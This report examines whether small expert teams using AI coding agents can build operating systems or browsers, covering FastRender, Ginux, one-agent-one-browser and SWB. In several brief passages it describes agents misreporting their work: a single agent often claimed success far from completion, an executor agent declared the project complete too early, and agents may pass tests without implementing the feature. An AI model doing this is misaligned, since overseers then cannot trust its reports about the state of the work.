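# Whether a small expert team can build an operating system or browser with AI coding agents

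## What the claim says and what an operating system or browser requires

An operating system is the software that controls a computer's hardware and shares it among other programs. Examples include Windows, macOS and the many systems that use the Linux kernel. A web browser, such as Chrome, Firefox or Safari, fetches pages from the internet, displays them and runs the programs that many of them contain. Both are among the largest things programmers make, and thousands of people have worked on the established ones over decades. In 2026, some individuals and small teams used coding agents to produce new browsers, new operating-system kernels and a new C compiler (a program that turns C source code into machine instructions), some of them within days. A coding agent is an AI model that writes code, runs it, reads the results and revises the code over many steps, without a person typing each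 change.

Whether a small expert team can now build an operating system or a browser depends a good deal on what "build" means.

### Two claims and three levels of completion

The weak claim is that agents let a few experts produce a *demonstration*, meaning software that boots or displays chosen pages but that people do not use for ordinary work. The strong claim is that agents let the same few experts produce a *dependable product* that could replace an established system. Strangers can rely on such a product. It gets security fixes and works with a broad range of hardware or websites, and someone keeps maintaining it. Much software falls between the two, and *usable software* here means software that someone uses for real tasks while accepting known gaps.

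The weak claim is easy to find in print. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that sells an AI code editor, used hundreds of agents to write a browser called FastRender. Fortune (2026) wrote that the agents worked for a week without human guidance on a project that "could take months for a human team". In *Ginux*, Kurtzer reports that a single agent task under his direction took eleven days to produce a kernel that runs some existing Linux programs. He calls Ginux a research prototype with narrow compatibility and no independent security audit, and does not claim that it is ready for production or equivalent to Linux.

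Fewer people make the strong claim, and its clearest version is a forecast by Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI-assisted programming. On 8 January 2026, in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, Willison (2026) predicted that within three years "somebody will have built a full web browser mostly using AI assistance", and that this would not even be surprising. The prediction sets no team size or standard of quality, although "a full web browser" sounds like the strong claim. Eleven days later, after running FastRender and seeing legible pages with obvious glitches, Willison wrote in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that this was "more-or-less the quality of result I had in mind". He did not expect such projects to compete with Chrome, Firefox or WebKit (the engine inside Safari) any time soon. The forecast was therefore close to the weak claim,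 and by Willison's own reading it may have come true almost three years early.

On 27 January, after trying a much smaller browser that one engineer made with one agent in three days, Willison (2026) raised his prediction to "a production-grade web browser built by a small team using AI assistance" by 2029. That is most of the strong claim, but probably not all of it, since a browser can be production-grade and still give nobody a reason to leave Chrome.

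The level that software reaches depends on who uses it and for what, as well as on its code. Ladybird, a browser from a small expert team using agents, released its first alpha version on 23 November 2026 for "early adopters who don't mind bugs". It is usable software for someone who reads the news in it. The project says on its website that the browser "isn't ready to replace your everyday browser yet", so it is not yet a dependable product.

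### The parts of an operating system

When a computer starts, its firmware loads the kernel into memory and hands over control. The kernel, the core of the operating system, manages memory, processes, files and devices for all other programs. It gives each running program its own region of memory, so that a crash in one does not corrupt the rest, and switches the processor among programs many times a second. Ordinary programs cannot access the hardware directly, so they make requests to the kernel, known as system calls, to do things such as open a file or send data over the network. Linux has several hundred system calls, and to run Linux programs, a new kernel must reproduce the behaviour of the calls those programs use, including in unusual cases.

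Drivers are code that operates particular devices, such as a graphics card or network adapter. File systems organize the numbered blocks of a disk into named files and folders, and they must keep the data intact if the power fails during a write. User programs run on top of all this. They include the first process, which starts the others (systemd, on most Linux systems), as well as the command line, the desktop and the applications.

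Most of the Linux kernel's code is in its drivers. The Linux blogger sk, in *Linux Kernel 7.2 Hits 43 Million Lines*, measured about 6.35 million lines in the AMD graphics driver and attributes very little of the kernel's growth to scheduling or memory-management code. A new kernel can avoid nearly all of this driver code if it runs only in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, because the emulated machine has a short list of standard devices. It can also use existing user programs. Ginux boots those of Rocky Linux 10, an existing distribution, which people wrote long before any agent was involved. This is a legitimate approach, and Linux itself started out with programs from the GNU project, but "wrote an operating system" may then mean "wrote the kernel, for one kind of machine".

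### The parts of a browser

A browser's networking code opens an encrypted connection to a server and receives a page as text. A parser turns the text into a tree of elements, such as headings, paragraphs, images and buttons. It must handle broken markup exactly as the HTML standard prescribes, because many real pages contain it. The style system then determines which CSS rules apply to each element, layout code calculates the size and position of every box, and further code paints the boxes and combines them into the picture on the screen.

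Meanwhile, the JavaScript engine runs the page's programs, which can change the tree at any moment. The browser then has to redo style and layout fast enough that the user does not notice. Current JavaScript engines therefore translate frequently run code into machine code while the page is running. The browser engine is all the software that turns HTML, CSS and JavaScript into a working page.

A screenshot of a browser doesn't show whether it isolates web pages. Every page is untrusted code, and a hostile one may exploit a bug in the parser or the JavaScript engine. Browsers limit the damage by running pages in separate processes with very few permissions (sandboxing), so a page that takes over its own process still cannot read the user's files or another site's passwords.

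A browser also requires a lot of other work. Between June and October 2026, Ladybird's monthly news covered sandboxing, download management, private browsing, video on Twitch and YouTube, a new style engine, security hardening with the firm Trail of Bits, and a JavaScript compiler. A demonstration can omit most of that, and it can also rely on the operating system. Willison (2026), in posts tagged “browser-challenge”, mentions that the three-day browser uses the frameworks of Windows, macOS and Linux to draw text and images. He considers this reasonable, but it means the project did not have to solve those two hard problems itself.

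### How large the established systems are

Linux is only a kernel, so its figures leave out user programs. Its source had 41.6 million lines on 1 November 2026, of which 31.4 million were code and the rest comments and blank lines, according to a count by the news site Phoronix quoted in Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026). Firefox is about as big. Open Hub, a site that analyses open-source projects, counted 44.7 million lines in 47 languages, 32.7 million of them code, though the count is undated. Much of the Firefox source is tests rather than the browser itself. In 2020, *SLOC the Web*, a comparison on a personal blog, put the source at 2.7 gigabytes with tests and 1.2 without.

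*Development statistics for 6.19* (Corbet, 2026) counts 2,141 developers and 14,344 commits (recorded sets of changes) in the Linux release of February 2026. *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever and delivers faster storage* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that by October a release took in 18,765 commits from 3,021 developers, 807 of them new. Neither developer count is a headcount in the usual sense, since a person who sends one small fix counts the same as a person who works on Linux full time. The October figures also include AI-driven work. Jakub Kicinski, a maintainer of the networking code, estimated that a third to a half of the 648 networking patches in the next-release stream were low-priority AI-driven fixes, cleanups and clarifications. The February figures are therefore probably the better guide to what Linux needed before the surge in such work.

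There is an older, rougher estimate for Firefox. Around 2020, a Mozilla engineer who posts as bzbarsky counted the people who had committed code. One method gave 359, which he was sure was too low. Another gave 1,265, which was more than Mozilla's entire staff.

Google does most of the work on Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. *Announcing Supporters of Chromium-based Browsers* (Sreekanta, 2025) put Google's share of contributions in 2024 at about 94 percent, or more than 100,000 commits. That implies an average of at least 290 commits a day from all contributors, weekends included. *Chromium Digest* (Chromium Daily Digest, 2026), an automated summary, listed 705 commits for 25 March 2026. A team that wants to replace Chrome has to match the existing code and keep up with these changes, although many of them don't affect any website.

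### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own only produces text. An agent combines the model with a harness, a program that carries out some of that text as commands. In each cycle, the harness gives the model the task and some of the files. The model responds with an action, such as an edit or an instruction to compile. The harness performs the action and returns the output, often an error message, which the model uses to choose its next action. When working on a kernel, an agent might write the code for a system call, compile it, boot the kernel in an emulator, find in the log that a test program crashed, and return to the code. Human kernel developers follow much the same process, but more slowly and with interruptions.

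Kurtzer describes a division of labour in which the human defines the architecture, constraints, milestones, acceptance criteria and stopping points, and the agent repeatedly implements, runs, diagnoses and revises the code within those limits. He counts the human's expertise among the things that keep this loop on course, which is one reason to read these projects as evidence about experts rather than about anyone with access to a coding agent.

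A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, far less than a large codebase. On long projects, agents therefore rely on notes, test results and the history of past changes, all stored outside the model. The change history also lets several agents share a codebase much as human programmers do, with each agent working on its own copy and merging finished changes into a common one. As with human programmers, two agents may fix the same bug in incompatible ways, or one may break code that another relies on.

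Projects have organised their agents in different ways. Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026) describes 16 agents that worked in parallel on one codebase without active human intervention. According to Willison, Cursor used a hierarchy in which planners and sub-planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was complete. Ginux and the three-day browser each came from a single agent, so a demonstration evidently does not require multiple agents.

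### Why automatic tests matter so much

The loop works only as well as its feedback. If the compiler is the only check, an agent can build on a mistake that compiles for days. A person could inspect every step, but their reading speed would then limit the project, and most of the advantage of using agents would be lost.

Conformance tests, which are public tests of whether software follows a standard, let an agent check its work without a human looking at it. The main collections for browsers are Web Platform Tests, which cover HTML, CSS and much else, and test262, which covers JavaScript. A typical test262 file runs a few lines of JavaScript and raises an error if the outcome departs from the specification. Some Web Platform Tests have the browser draw two pages, one that uses the feature being tested and one that should produce the same picture by simpler means, and then compare the pixels.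 Both kinds of test give the agent a result within seconds, often with details of what went wrong.

Willison calls these suites "the cheat code" and chose the browser for his forecast largely because of them. He also points out that AI companies trained their recent models on programming problems whose answers a program can likewise check. Few ambitious software projects come with a detailed written standard and a large set of ready-made tests, so coding agents' success with a browser may not carry over to software whose requirements its customers have never written down.

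Operating systems have their own test suites, but existing programs can also serve as tests. If an unmodified Linux program runs on a new kernel, the kernel has handled that program's system calls well enough. If the program crashes, the agent can work on that failure next. The Linux kernel could serve as a similar test for Anthropic's compiler, which can compile it.

Software can pass its tests and still be incorrect, though, because a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Willison himself mentions, alongside the formal tests, the "informal websites-in-the-wild" that a browser must also handle, and these have no expected results to check against. Conformance tests also do little to show that a browser is fast or can withstand an attacker, and an agent may write code that passes a particular test without implementing the feature being tested. Automatic checks can help a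 project reach a demonstration and go somewhat further, but the strong claim needs other evidence.

### Lines of code, speed and output

Reports of agent-written software nearly always give a line count, which is less informative than it looks. On the same version of Linux, sk got totals from 40.4 to 43.2 million lines using four counting tools, mainly because one tool skips a type of hardware-description file and another counts every file of any kind. Lines also differ in how much logic they contain. By one of those tools, header files make up a quarter of the lines but contain only about 2.5 percent of the branching logic. Much of the AMD graphics code consists of machine-generated register definitions. A lower count can also reflect an improvement, as when Linux 7.1 dropped more than 140,000 lines of obsolete code.

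One of the tools even converts lines into money. It estimates that rebuilding Linux would take 595 people 220 months and cost $1.47 billion. The estimate comes from COCOMO, a cost model from 1981, and in the version that the tool uses the effort in person-months is

2.4 × K^1.05

where K is the number of lines of code in thousands. Apart from fixed constants, nothing else about the software enters into it. The same formula values FastRender's roughly 1.6 million lines at about 460 person-years, and the 20,000 lines of the three-day browser at between four and five. Yet Willison opened his own blog in both, and both displayed it mostly correctly. FastRender attempted more than the smaller browser did, so the comparison is not quite fair, but nobody would guess from the two displays that one program was eighty times as long as the other.

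When AI speeds up only part of a job, total output also rises by less than the speedup in that part. A speedup is the time work takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI, so 2x means half the time. If writing code fills 40 percent of a developer's week and agents make it four times as fast, the week's work takes 0.6 + 0.4/4 = 0.7 of a week, a speedup of about 1.4x.

Output, the amount of work people finish in a given period, can rise even if nobody works faster. Commits to Linux rose by 31 percent between the February and October releases, but the number of developers rose by 41 percent, so commits per developer fell from 6.7 to 6.2. Kicinski also estimates that many of the extra networking patches were for things nobody had thought urgent. None of this shows how long any one patch took, with or without AI.

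METR's experiments measure how much AI speeds up developers by randomly assigning which tasks use AI. For a whole browser, only the time with AI has been measured. Cursor's agents spent a week on FastRender, but Fortune's figure of months for a human team is a guess, because no human team did the same job.

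## FastRender, a browser written by hundreds of agents

FastRender began around November 2025 as a side project of Wilson Lin, an engineer at Cursor, who wanted to see how the newest models would handle a much harder task than usual. In *Wilson Lin on FastRender*, Willison (2026) quotes Lin's reasons for choosing a browser engine: the project is ambitious, the specifications are thorough, and anyone can see on the screen how well the engine works. Once it seemed that many agents could work on it together, Cursor made it an official research project and gave it far more computing power. Lin was mainly studying the harness that coordinated the agents, and used the browser to test it.

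### How Cursor organised the agents

The first attempts used one agent. In *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to plan an engine without JavaScript in detail, then repeatedly telling it to keep going. The model wrote good code in small pieces, but it lost track of the whole, got stuck on details and often reported success when it was far from finished. Lin next had the agent work out the dependencies between tasks, and he manually started agents on those that could run in parallel. This produced more code, but the code wasn't much better. He also switched to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and later GPT-5.2, which followed instructions more precisely. By then a single agent could produce a simple browser without JavaScript, but he judged that it would take far too long to build a complete engine.

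When Lin first ran many agents together, they all had the same role. They shared a file that recorded who was doing what, and an agent had to lock the file before changing it so that no two agents claimed the same task. Agents held the lock too long, forgot to release it or changed the file without it, and twenty of them did about as much work as one to three would have. Lin then tried letting every agent read the file freely and rejecting an agent's change only if the file had changed since that agent read it. This was more reliable, but the agents made small, safe changes and none took responsibility for the difficult parts of the browser.

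Lin then divided the roles. A planner wrote the plan, an executor took charge of it and assigned tasks to workers, and a judge decided afterwards whether another round was necessary. Each round now lasted as long as its slowest worker, and an agent heading in a bad direction could not correct course until the next round. So he dropped the separate planner and the judge and had the executor plan and delegate continuously. With nine or so jobs to do at once, the executor stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself, failed to merge their changes properly and declared the project complete too early.

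In the arrangement that lasted, a root planner is responsible for the entire goal and writes no code. It examines the current state of the project and issues specific tasks. If part of the work can stand alone, the planner starts a sub-planner for it, and sub-planners can start their own. Each worker carries out one task in its own copy of the code, without contacting other workers. It then writes a handoff describing the change and any concerns, findings or departures from the plan. The harness sends this to the planner that issued the task, so even a planner that has finished its part keeps receiving handoffs and can issue more tasks.

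Lin's announcement of 14 January 2026 includes a judge at the end of each cycle, but in his longer account the judge was dropped before the final design. The longer account is probably more reliable, because the announcement merges several designs into one. Willison saw one of these hierarchies running on 22 January. After 46 hours it had nine planners, 111 tasks in progress and 232 finished, all related to CSS.

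Lin found that most commits caused no merge conflict, even with hundreds of agents running, because the planners divided the work so that agents seldom touched the same code at the same time. Workers resolved the remaining conflicts themselves. He had tried an integrator, an agent that checked and merged all the workers' changes, but removed it because hundreds of workers ended up waiting for it.

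To limit drift, the gradual loss of the original goal, agents rewrote their notes instead of adding to them, and summarised their history when it became almost too long for the model to take in. They could also check their work against the web standards, which Lin put into the repository, and with the Rust compiler, which rejects many mistakes before a program runs. For part of the project, they compared screenshots of their pages with reference images. Even so, Lin wrote at launch that the system needed periodic fresh starts.

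### Lines, weeks and agents

Cursor's staff gave very different sizes for the browser. Michael Truell, the chief executive, announced more than 3 million lines on X, a figure repeated in Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor’s AI-built browser FastRender* (2026). Lin announced over 1 million lines in 1,000 files. Willison's *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (27 January 2026) put the browser at about 1.6 million lines of Rust.

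The line counts differ mostly because people counted different things. Buntz (2026), in *Cursor is using AI to build the next Cursor*, reports 3.16 million lines in the repository's Rust files, including other people's libraries, test material, the agents' scratch directories and generated documentation. He also quotes Jordan Topoleski, Cursor's chief operating officer, who put the agents' output at about 1.3 million lines in six days. The code kept growing after the announcement, which may explain the rest of the difference. A fair estimate of what the agents wrote is therefore 1 to 1.6 million lines, while 3 million is closer to the size of the repository.

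The "week" refers to the longest continuous run, when the agents made most of the commits. The research project around it took about three weeks, and Lin's solo experiments had started well before that. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm tackles one of software's hardest problems* correctly gives both "nearly a week" and "several weeks".

Cursor split the browser into several streams of work and gave each its own large machine, which ran one harness with about 300 agents at a time. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were running at once, which implies six or seven machines. Lin says many thousands of agents took part in total. They made about 1,000 commits an hour at their fastest, but averaged fewer than 180 an hour over the week, based on the just under 30,000 commits in the repository when Willison interviewed Lin.

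Nobody outside Cursor knows what this cost. Software Improvement Group repeats an estimate of 10 to 20 trillion tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies charge), worth several million dollars at list prices, but the estimate seems to come from a chatbot's answer. The screen that Willison saw allows a rough check. If its counters show tokens, about 120 agents had used 13.4 billion in 46 hours. At that rate, 2,000 agents would use about 0.8 trillion in a week. Lin speaks of trillions, which may include earlier runs. Either amount is far more than an individual would normally buy, and Buntz describes Lin's token budget as essentially unlimited.

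### What the browser displayed

Willison compiled FastRender on a Mac on 19 January. Google's home page rendered mostly correctly, although the buttons lacked their proper styling, a huge plus sign appeared beside the search button, and the tab had a garbled name. On his own blog, a closing quotation mark that should have appeared once appeared several times. A few days later Lin showed him the project's GitHub page, Wikipedia and CNN in FastRender, all usable but a little slow. Buntz noticed black boxes where some of the pictures should have been.

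FastRender could not run JavaScript on any of these pages. Its JavaScript engine was unfinished, and one of the agents had added a setting to turn it on and left it off. Without JavaScript, a browser can show a news article but cannot run a web application. Lin's posts give no scores on Web Platform Tests or test262, so the evidence for how much of the web FastRender could display is a handful of well-known pages.

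### The builds that failed

Two days after Cursor announced the browser, embedding-shapes (2026) reported in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* that compiling the published code failed with 34 errors and 94 warnings. None of the latest 100 commits compiled cleanly. The repository's automatic builds were also failing, partly because of errors in their configuration files, and Cursor had supplied no build instructions or known working version. The author did not expect a rival to Chrome, but considered code that compiles and displays a trivial HTML file a reasonable minimum. In their view, Cursor's post gave the impression of a working prototype without showing that much.

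Lin replied that the harness sometimes leaves the code incomplete but gets it working again, and that the code was incomplete at the time of the post. He merged a newer version that compiled. Willison, who called the scepticism "unsurprising", followed the new instructions and got a working window.

Lin's explanation fits the way he ran the agents. At first he required every commit to be free of errors, but then one typo could hold up the whole system while workers left their own tasks to try to fix it. So he let agents commit code with small errors and rely on others to fix them soon afterwards. He said the errors did not accumulate. But with hundreds of agents each introducing an occasional error, the code may never be free of errors, even if each one lasts only minutes.

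For the same reason, the test of 100 commits is too small to support embedding-shapes' suspicion that the code had never compiled. At the run's average pace, 100 commits amount to roughly half an hour of work. The complaint about the missing version is still valid, though. Lin later suggested keeping a separate "green" branch, where an agent regularly copies the code and repairs it before release. If Cursor had published from such a branch, it would probably have avoided most of this dispute.

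It is less clear who made the repair. embedding-shapes noticed that author names and email addresses changed in the commit history, and suspected that a person had patched the code by hand. Lin later described the agents' work as "almost entirely runnable" without human intervention, which does not rule out some intervention.

### How much of it was "from scratch"

FastRender relies on existing libraries, although Cursor had said that the agents built it from scratch. It uses Skia to draw graphics and HarfBuzz to select and place characters. It uses components of Servo, a browser engine that began at Mozilla, to read HTML and match CSS rules to elements. Taffy handles flexbox and grid, two CSS methods for arranging boxes on a page. The code also includes QuickJS, an existing JavaScript engine, alongside the unfinished engine, which grew out of a JavaScript parser that Lin had written as a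 personal project.

FastRender was more than a wrapper around Servo, despite what some critics concluded. Willison pointed to its glitches, which an established engine would not have produced. Gregory Terzian, who helps maintain Servo, had a low opinion of the code but agreed that the agents had done more than connect libraries and had not copied an existing engine. However, Software Improvement Group quotes the blogger Stefan Todoran, who found that the agents' planning documents used Servo and Chromium as guides.

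Lin conceded part of the objection. He had never told the agents which components to write themselves, and he thinks they should have replaced some of the libraries they chose with their own code. Taffy was left over from the early, simpler version, and the agents had since been modifying their copy of it. Lin believes an agent added QuickJS because it needed a JavaScript engine before the agents assigned to write one had finished. Willison thought an impatient engineer in a large company might do the same. In a later run, Lin listed the libraries that agents must not use, which he says fixed the problem.

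He also proposed a standard that a new browser may use a library if other major browsers use it too. Skia and HarfBuzz meet it, since Chrome uses both. Taffy does not, because layout is one of a browser engine's main functions. Lin said the agents were writing the older block, inline and table layouts themselves. Willison considered the use of Taffy the critics' strongest point but thought it diminished the achievement only a little. By Lin's standard, the January version was not written from scratch, but most of what makes it a browser engine was new code.

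### Terzian's objection to the design

Terzian's criticism is more serious because it would apply even if the agents had written every line. Buntz quotes him calling the code "a tangle of spaghetti" with a design that could never support a real web engine. Terzian gives a specific example in comments posted as polyglotfacto. A browser works through a queue of tasks, such as running a script or responding to a click. After each task, it must run any waiting microtasks, which are small follow-up jobs, before it starts the next. Under the HTML standard, redrawing the page is also a task, so microtasks must run after it too. The notes in FastRender's rendering loop instead describe redrawing, and the animation code that runs with it, as separate from normal tasks. A browser built that way can run parts of a page's code in an order the standard forbids. The January demonstrations could not have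 revealed this because the pages' scripts were not running.

Software Improvement Group, which sells code-analysis software, reached a similar verdict by measuring the code. It gave FastRender 1.3 out of 5 for maintainability, among the worst 5 percent of the systems it sees, and 2.1 for architecture. It estimated that a typical change would take about four times as long as in a codebase that scores 4. It also estimated that the code represents roughly 110 person-years of work. The COCOMO formula gives about four times that for 1.6 million lines, so neither estimate deserves much weight. The firm did not test how well the browser follows web standards.

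Lin accepts that the architecture of the first, JavaScript-free version could not grow into a full browser, and he blames his initial specification. In the later run, the agents split the single large program into many self-contained packages. The change badly broke the code, but he reports that they had it working again within a few days. Compilation also took far less of their time afterwards. The disk had been a bottleneck because hundreds of agents were compiling one large program on the same machine. This is some evidence that agents can repair a bad structure, but it doesn't settle Terzian's point about web standards, and nobody outside Cursor has published an assessment of the restructured code. Willison did not defend the design. He said that he had no agent-written code more than a few months old and that it was too early to judge how such code would hold up.

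Terzian objects to leaving the agents unsupervised, but he thinks AI can be useful for this work. He wants people to decide the architecture at every level, down to individual functions where necessary, and agents to fill in features that follow an established pattern. An expert would review the results at intervals, and he does not think a judge agent can replace that expert. He expects that a small expert team working this way could write a browser engine and might well be more productive than one without AI.

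### What people decided

According to the headline of the Fortune article *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026), the agents worked "with no human help". This is accurate only during a run. Lin told Willison that once a run starts, people can't steer it and can only stop it.

Between runs, Lin and his colleagues chose the project, designed the hierarchy, picked the models and divided the browser into streams of work. They also read the logs and rewrote the instructions when they disliked the results. An early instruction to implement the web standards sent agents deep into obscure features that hardly any page uses, so the team had to reword it. The agents neglected speed until the team asked for it explicitly and enforced time limits. They also did not always notice when their code leaked memory or froze, so the team had to add tools to keep such programs under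 control.

Small changes in the wording of prompts had large effects. Planners produced only a few tasks when told to generate "many tasks", but were far more ambitious when asked for 20 to 100. Lin concluded at launch that prompts mattered more than the harness or the choice of model. His team was still learning how to build a browser, so FastRender doesn't show what agents can do when directed by people who already know browser engines well.

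### What became of it

In January, Lin listed JavaScript that can act on the page and sandboxed processes among the project's goals in the README for *FastRender* (under his GitHub account, wilsonzlin), and warned that the code might not be stable. Cursor's published research has since turned to other software. In July, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin (2026) called the browser the flagship of the experiments earlier in the year. He compared an old and a new swarm on a rewrite of SQLite, a widely used database, and found that better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

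FastRender is a demonstration that Cursor never meant for outside use. Jonas Nelle, another of the company's engineers, told Goldman that he would not delete Chrome for it. FastRender does support the weak claim about what agents can do, though Cursor paid for an enormous amount of computing. It is doubtful that the job needed so many agents. Within two weeks of the announcement, embedding-shapes responded with the three-day browser, built with a single agent. Imustaskforhelp, a commenter on Hacker News, later wondered whether so many agents were ever better than one person with one agent. Willison, who had thought FastRender looked like the first convincing example, answered that he was still waiting for one.

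## Two browsers made by one person directing agents

FastRender, a browser written by hundreds of agents, left open whether building a browser takes that many. Two other browsers from 2026 help to answer that. In January, the developer embedding-shapes made one-agent-one-browser in three days with a single agent. *AI is building me a web browser* (Rašić, 2026) describes the second, SWB, after seven weeks of work in October and November. Rašić uses SWB to read websites, although he has never looked at its code and couldn't read it if he did.

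### Three days with one agent

one-agent-one-browser was a reply to Cursor. In announcing FastRender, the company had written that the question of whether more agents could scale up autonomous coding "has a more optimistic answer than we expected". To embedding-shapes this was a strange conclusion to draw from code that didn't compile. So they set out to match FastRender's output with one agent and far less code. They allowed themselves three days and no third-party Rust libraries, though the browser could use libraries that commonly come with an operating system. It had to run on Linux, Windows and macOS and display some websites.

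The agent was OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.2. The developer, embedding-shapes, posts on Hacker News as embedding-shape and describes the routine there in *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch in 20K LOC* (2026). They gave Codex a prompt and a screenshot, waited for it to finish, checked that the result worked and continued. A typical prompt named a site, such as Medium, and showed how it looked in Firefox with JavaScript turned off. Codex had to work out which features were missing, add them one by one and write tests to keep them working. At first embedding-shapes let one session run as long as possible, but eventually returned to their usual habit of starting a new one after each successful change. In each new session, Codex found the relevant code with ordinary commands for listing files and searching text.

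They had also put the web standards in the repository for the agent to consult, but as far as they could tell, it never opened them. It used the screenshots from Firefox as its target instead.

The browser came to about 20,000 lines. In the copy of the Hacker News discussion on frontpage, embedding-shapes said about 14,000 were for the engine and the Linux version and the other 6,000 for Windows and macOS support. They put the cost at about €19, three days' share of a €200 monthly subscription. They didn't know how many tokens the agent had used, and said they would not have tried this if they had been paying per token.

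On Willison's blog, the browser laid out the page and drew the colour gradients and a small vector icon correctly, but one image was missing, apparently because of an intermittent bug. On an old Windows 10 machine, another user tried a range of sites that don't need JavaScript and found the display "pretty chaotic", with text in odd sizes and places and links that were sometimes blue and sometimes underlined. This is partly because the browser has no default stylesheet, the built-in rules that make links blue and headings large when a page doesn't specify anything else. The user thought the browser did unusually well on Willison's blog and the Hacker News home page, so those two pages aren't a good basis for judging it.

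The browser uses no Rust libraries, but it still relies on code the agent didn't write. On Linux it links to 78 system libraries, for jobs that include graphics, image formats and encryption. One sceptical reader pointed out that FreeType, a common library for drawing characters, has about 30,000 lines, 50% more than the whole browser. Relying on such libraries helps explain why the browser is so short.

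one-agent-one-browser has no JavaScript engine and can't submit forms. embedding-shapes said they had paid no attention to security and warned people not to open arbitrary websites in it without a sandbox. They weren't sure that it would stop a web page from loading files from the user's disk, and they expected a proper audit to find at least ten serious flaws. Willison called it "a very solid basic renderer", which seems about right. In the embedding-shape thread he also listed what would still make a real browser a huge project:

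- JavaScript that can change the page, with the layout updating promptly and correctly
- the rules that keep one website from interfering with another
- WebAssembly, which runs compiled programs inside a page, and the related graphics interfaces
- big applications such as Google Docs, and the many strange old websites that existing browsers have learned to display

Gregory Terzian, the Servo maintainer who had called FastRender's code a tangle, reviewed the new browser in the same thread and found its code clearly structured and easy to follow. He liked how it separated the parts specific to each operating system from the browser itself. His main suggestion was to document how its main loop corresponds to the one in the HTML standard. The new browser faced an easier test than the one FastRender failed, because his complaint about FastRender concerned the order in which a page's scripts run,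 and the new browser runs no scripts.

In reply, embedding-shapes said they hadn't looked deeply at the code themselves, especially the Windows and macOS parts. The written requirements, the small steps and the model may all have contributed to the structure that the expert approved of, but one project can't show how much each mattered.

### A browser specified as a list of pages

Rašić had tested new models for about a year and a half by asking each to make a small game from a one-sentence description, which the newest models can do easily. He wanted to know how an agent working entirely on its own would behave over a long period on a large project. He chose a browser because he considers it probably the most complex software people use every day.

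Rašić tells Claude, Anthropic's model, which pages should work. He wants to read the BBC and Ars Technica, read and post on Hacker News, and use Wikipedia, OpenStreetMap and GitHub. He isn't interested in Web Platform Tests, the other conformance suites or the technical design. Claude chose Rust, and it chooses the libraries. Rašić told it not to ask him technical questions. When it asks anyway, it recommends an option, and he always tells it to take that option.

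His ground rules are mostly about what counts as writing a browser:

- Claude may not copy code from an existing browser such as Chromium, Firefox or Ladybird.
- It may not use a finished engine, such as Servo or Blink for pages or V8 for JavaScript.
- It may use general-purpose libraries, for example to decode images or put things on the screen, but must write anything specific to browsers.
- It must record every library it uses and every source it consults, down to a blog post that suggested an approach.

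These rules are stricter than the ones FastRender's agents had. The ban on finished engines would have ruled out the JavaScript engine that one of those agents brought in.

Claude may still study how other browsers behave. When it needs to match something in Chromium, it writes a test page, runs it there, observes the result and makes SWB do the same. It also compares whole pages. On a BBC page, SWB places all 2,745 elements within 2 pixels of where Chromium puts them. A heading that wraps onto an extra line pushes down everything below it, so to get this result SWB must measure text, break lines and size images almost exactly as Chromium does on that page. The figure doesn't cover colours, menus or video, and the BBC was one of the sites Claude was working to get right.

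Rašić describes this as a clean-room implementation, which usually means the programmers never saw the original code. Claude probably saw some of it in training, since Chromium's source is public, and a record of what Claude consults during the project can't cover what it learned before. A Hacker News reader had raised the same problem with one-agent-one-browser and asked for proof that it contained no code from existing browsers. embedding-shapes didn't know how to provide that proof, because comparing the programs' text seemed too crude. Willison considers copying unlikely, arguing that an agent reciting a browser from memory would not have needed three days and thousands of changes. That is a good argument against wholesale copying, but copying of occasional functions would be much harder to rule out.

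### What SWB costs and what it can do

After seven weeks, SWB had around 400,000 lines of browser code, 500,000 lines of tests, 130,000 lines of tooling and 60,000 lines of documentation and specifications. The finished program takes up about 35 megabytes.

Rašić spent nothing extra on SWB. He already had a $100-a-month Claude subscription and let Claude work on it with whatever remained of his weekly allowance. He estimates that the same work would have cost $7,000 to $10,000 at usage prices. That is some 40 to 60 times the price of seven weeks of the subscription, about $160, even before allowing for the other work he did with it. The usage price is probably the better starting point for budgeting a similar project, because a team in a hurry would soon reach the limits of a flat-rate plan. Even $10,000 is little for a program of this size, since it would pay an experienced programmer for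 a few weeks at most.

SWB has its own JavaScript engine, which puts it well ahead of one-agent-one-browser on Willison's list. The engine interprets scripts step by step and doesn't translate the most frequently run parts into machine code as Chrome does. Rašić says SWB is not great at complex JavaScript applications, mainly because a browser has to provide a huge number of functions for scripts to use. He expects supporting most of them to be "a really long slog". SWB could display the post on X that opens his article, an announcement of Anthropic's stock-market listing.

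SWB runs only on Linux and saves nothing to disk, so cookies disappear when Rašić closes it. He takes advantage of this by opening random links in SWB so that sites can't track him across the web. An extension in his main browser adds an "Open in SWB" option to the right-click menu. By the definition used here, SWB is usable software, at least for its maker. The random links are better evidence than the BBC page because Claude did not prepare for them, but Rašić doesn't say how many display properly.

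### What nobody has checked

Rašić says he does not know how good the code is. He has "never looked at the code", does not intend to, and doesn't read or write Rust. He has had no maintenance problem so far, which is some evidence that the code is maintainable. In projects where embedding-shapes let agents work without controlling the design, they reported that a change took 20 to 30 minutes in the first day or two and up to an hour a few days later, as the agent struggled with the tangled code it had written. SWB is several weeks past that point. But Rašić is in no rush, so he might not notice a gradual slowdown.

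Claude wrote both the browser and its 500,000 lines of tests, so the tests are limited evidence that the browser works correctly. They can catch changes that break working features, but if Claude misunderstood a feature, its test may contain the same misunderstanding. The comparisons with Chromium avoid this problem, though they cover only the behaviour that Claude thought to compare.

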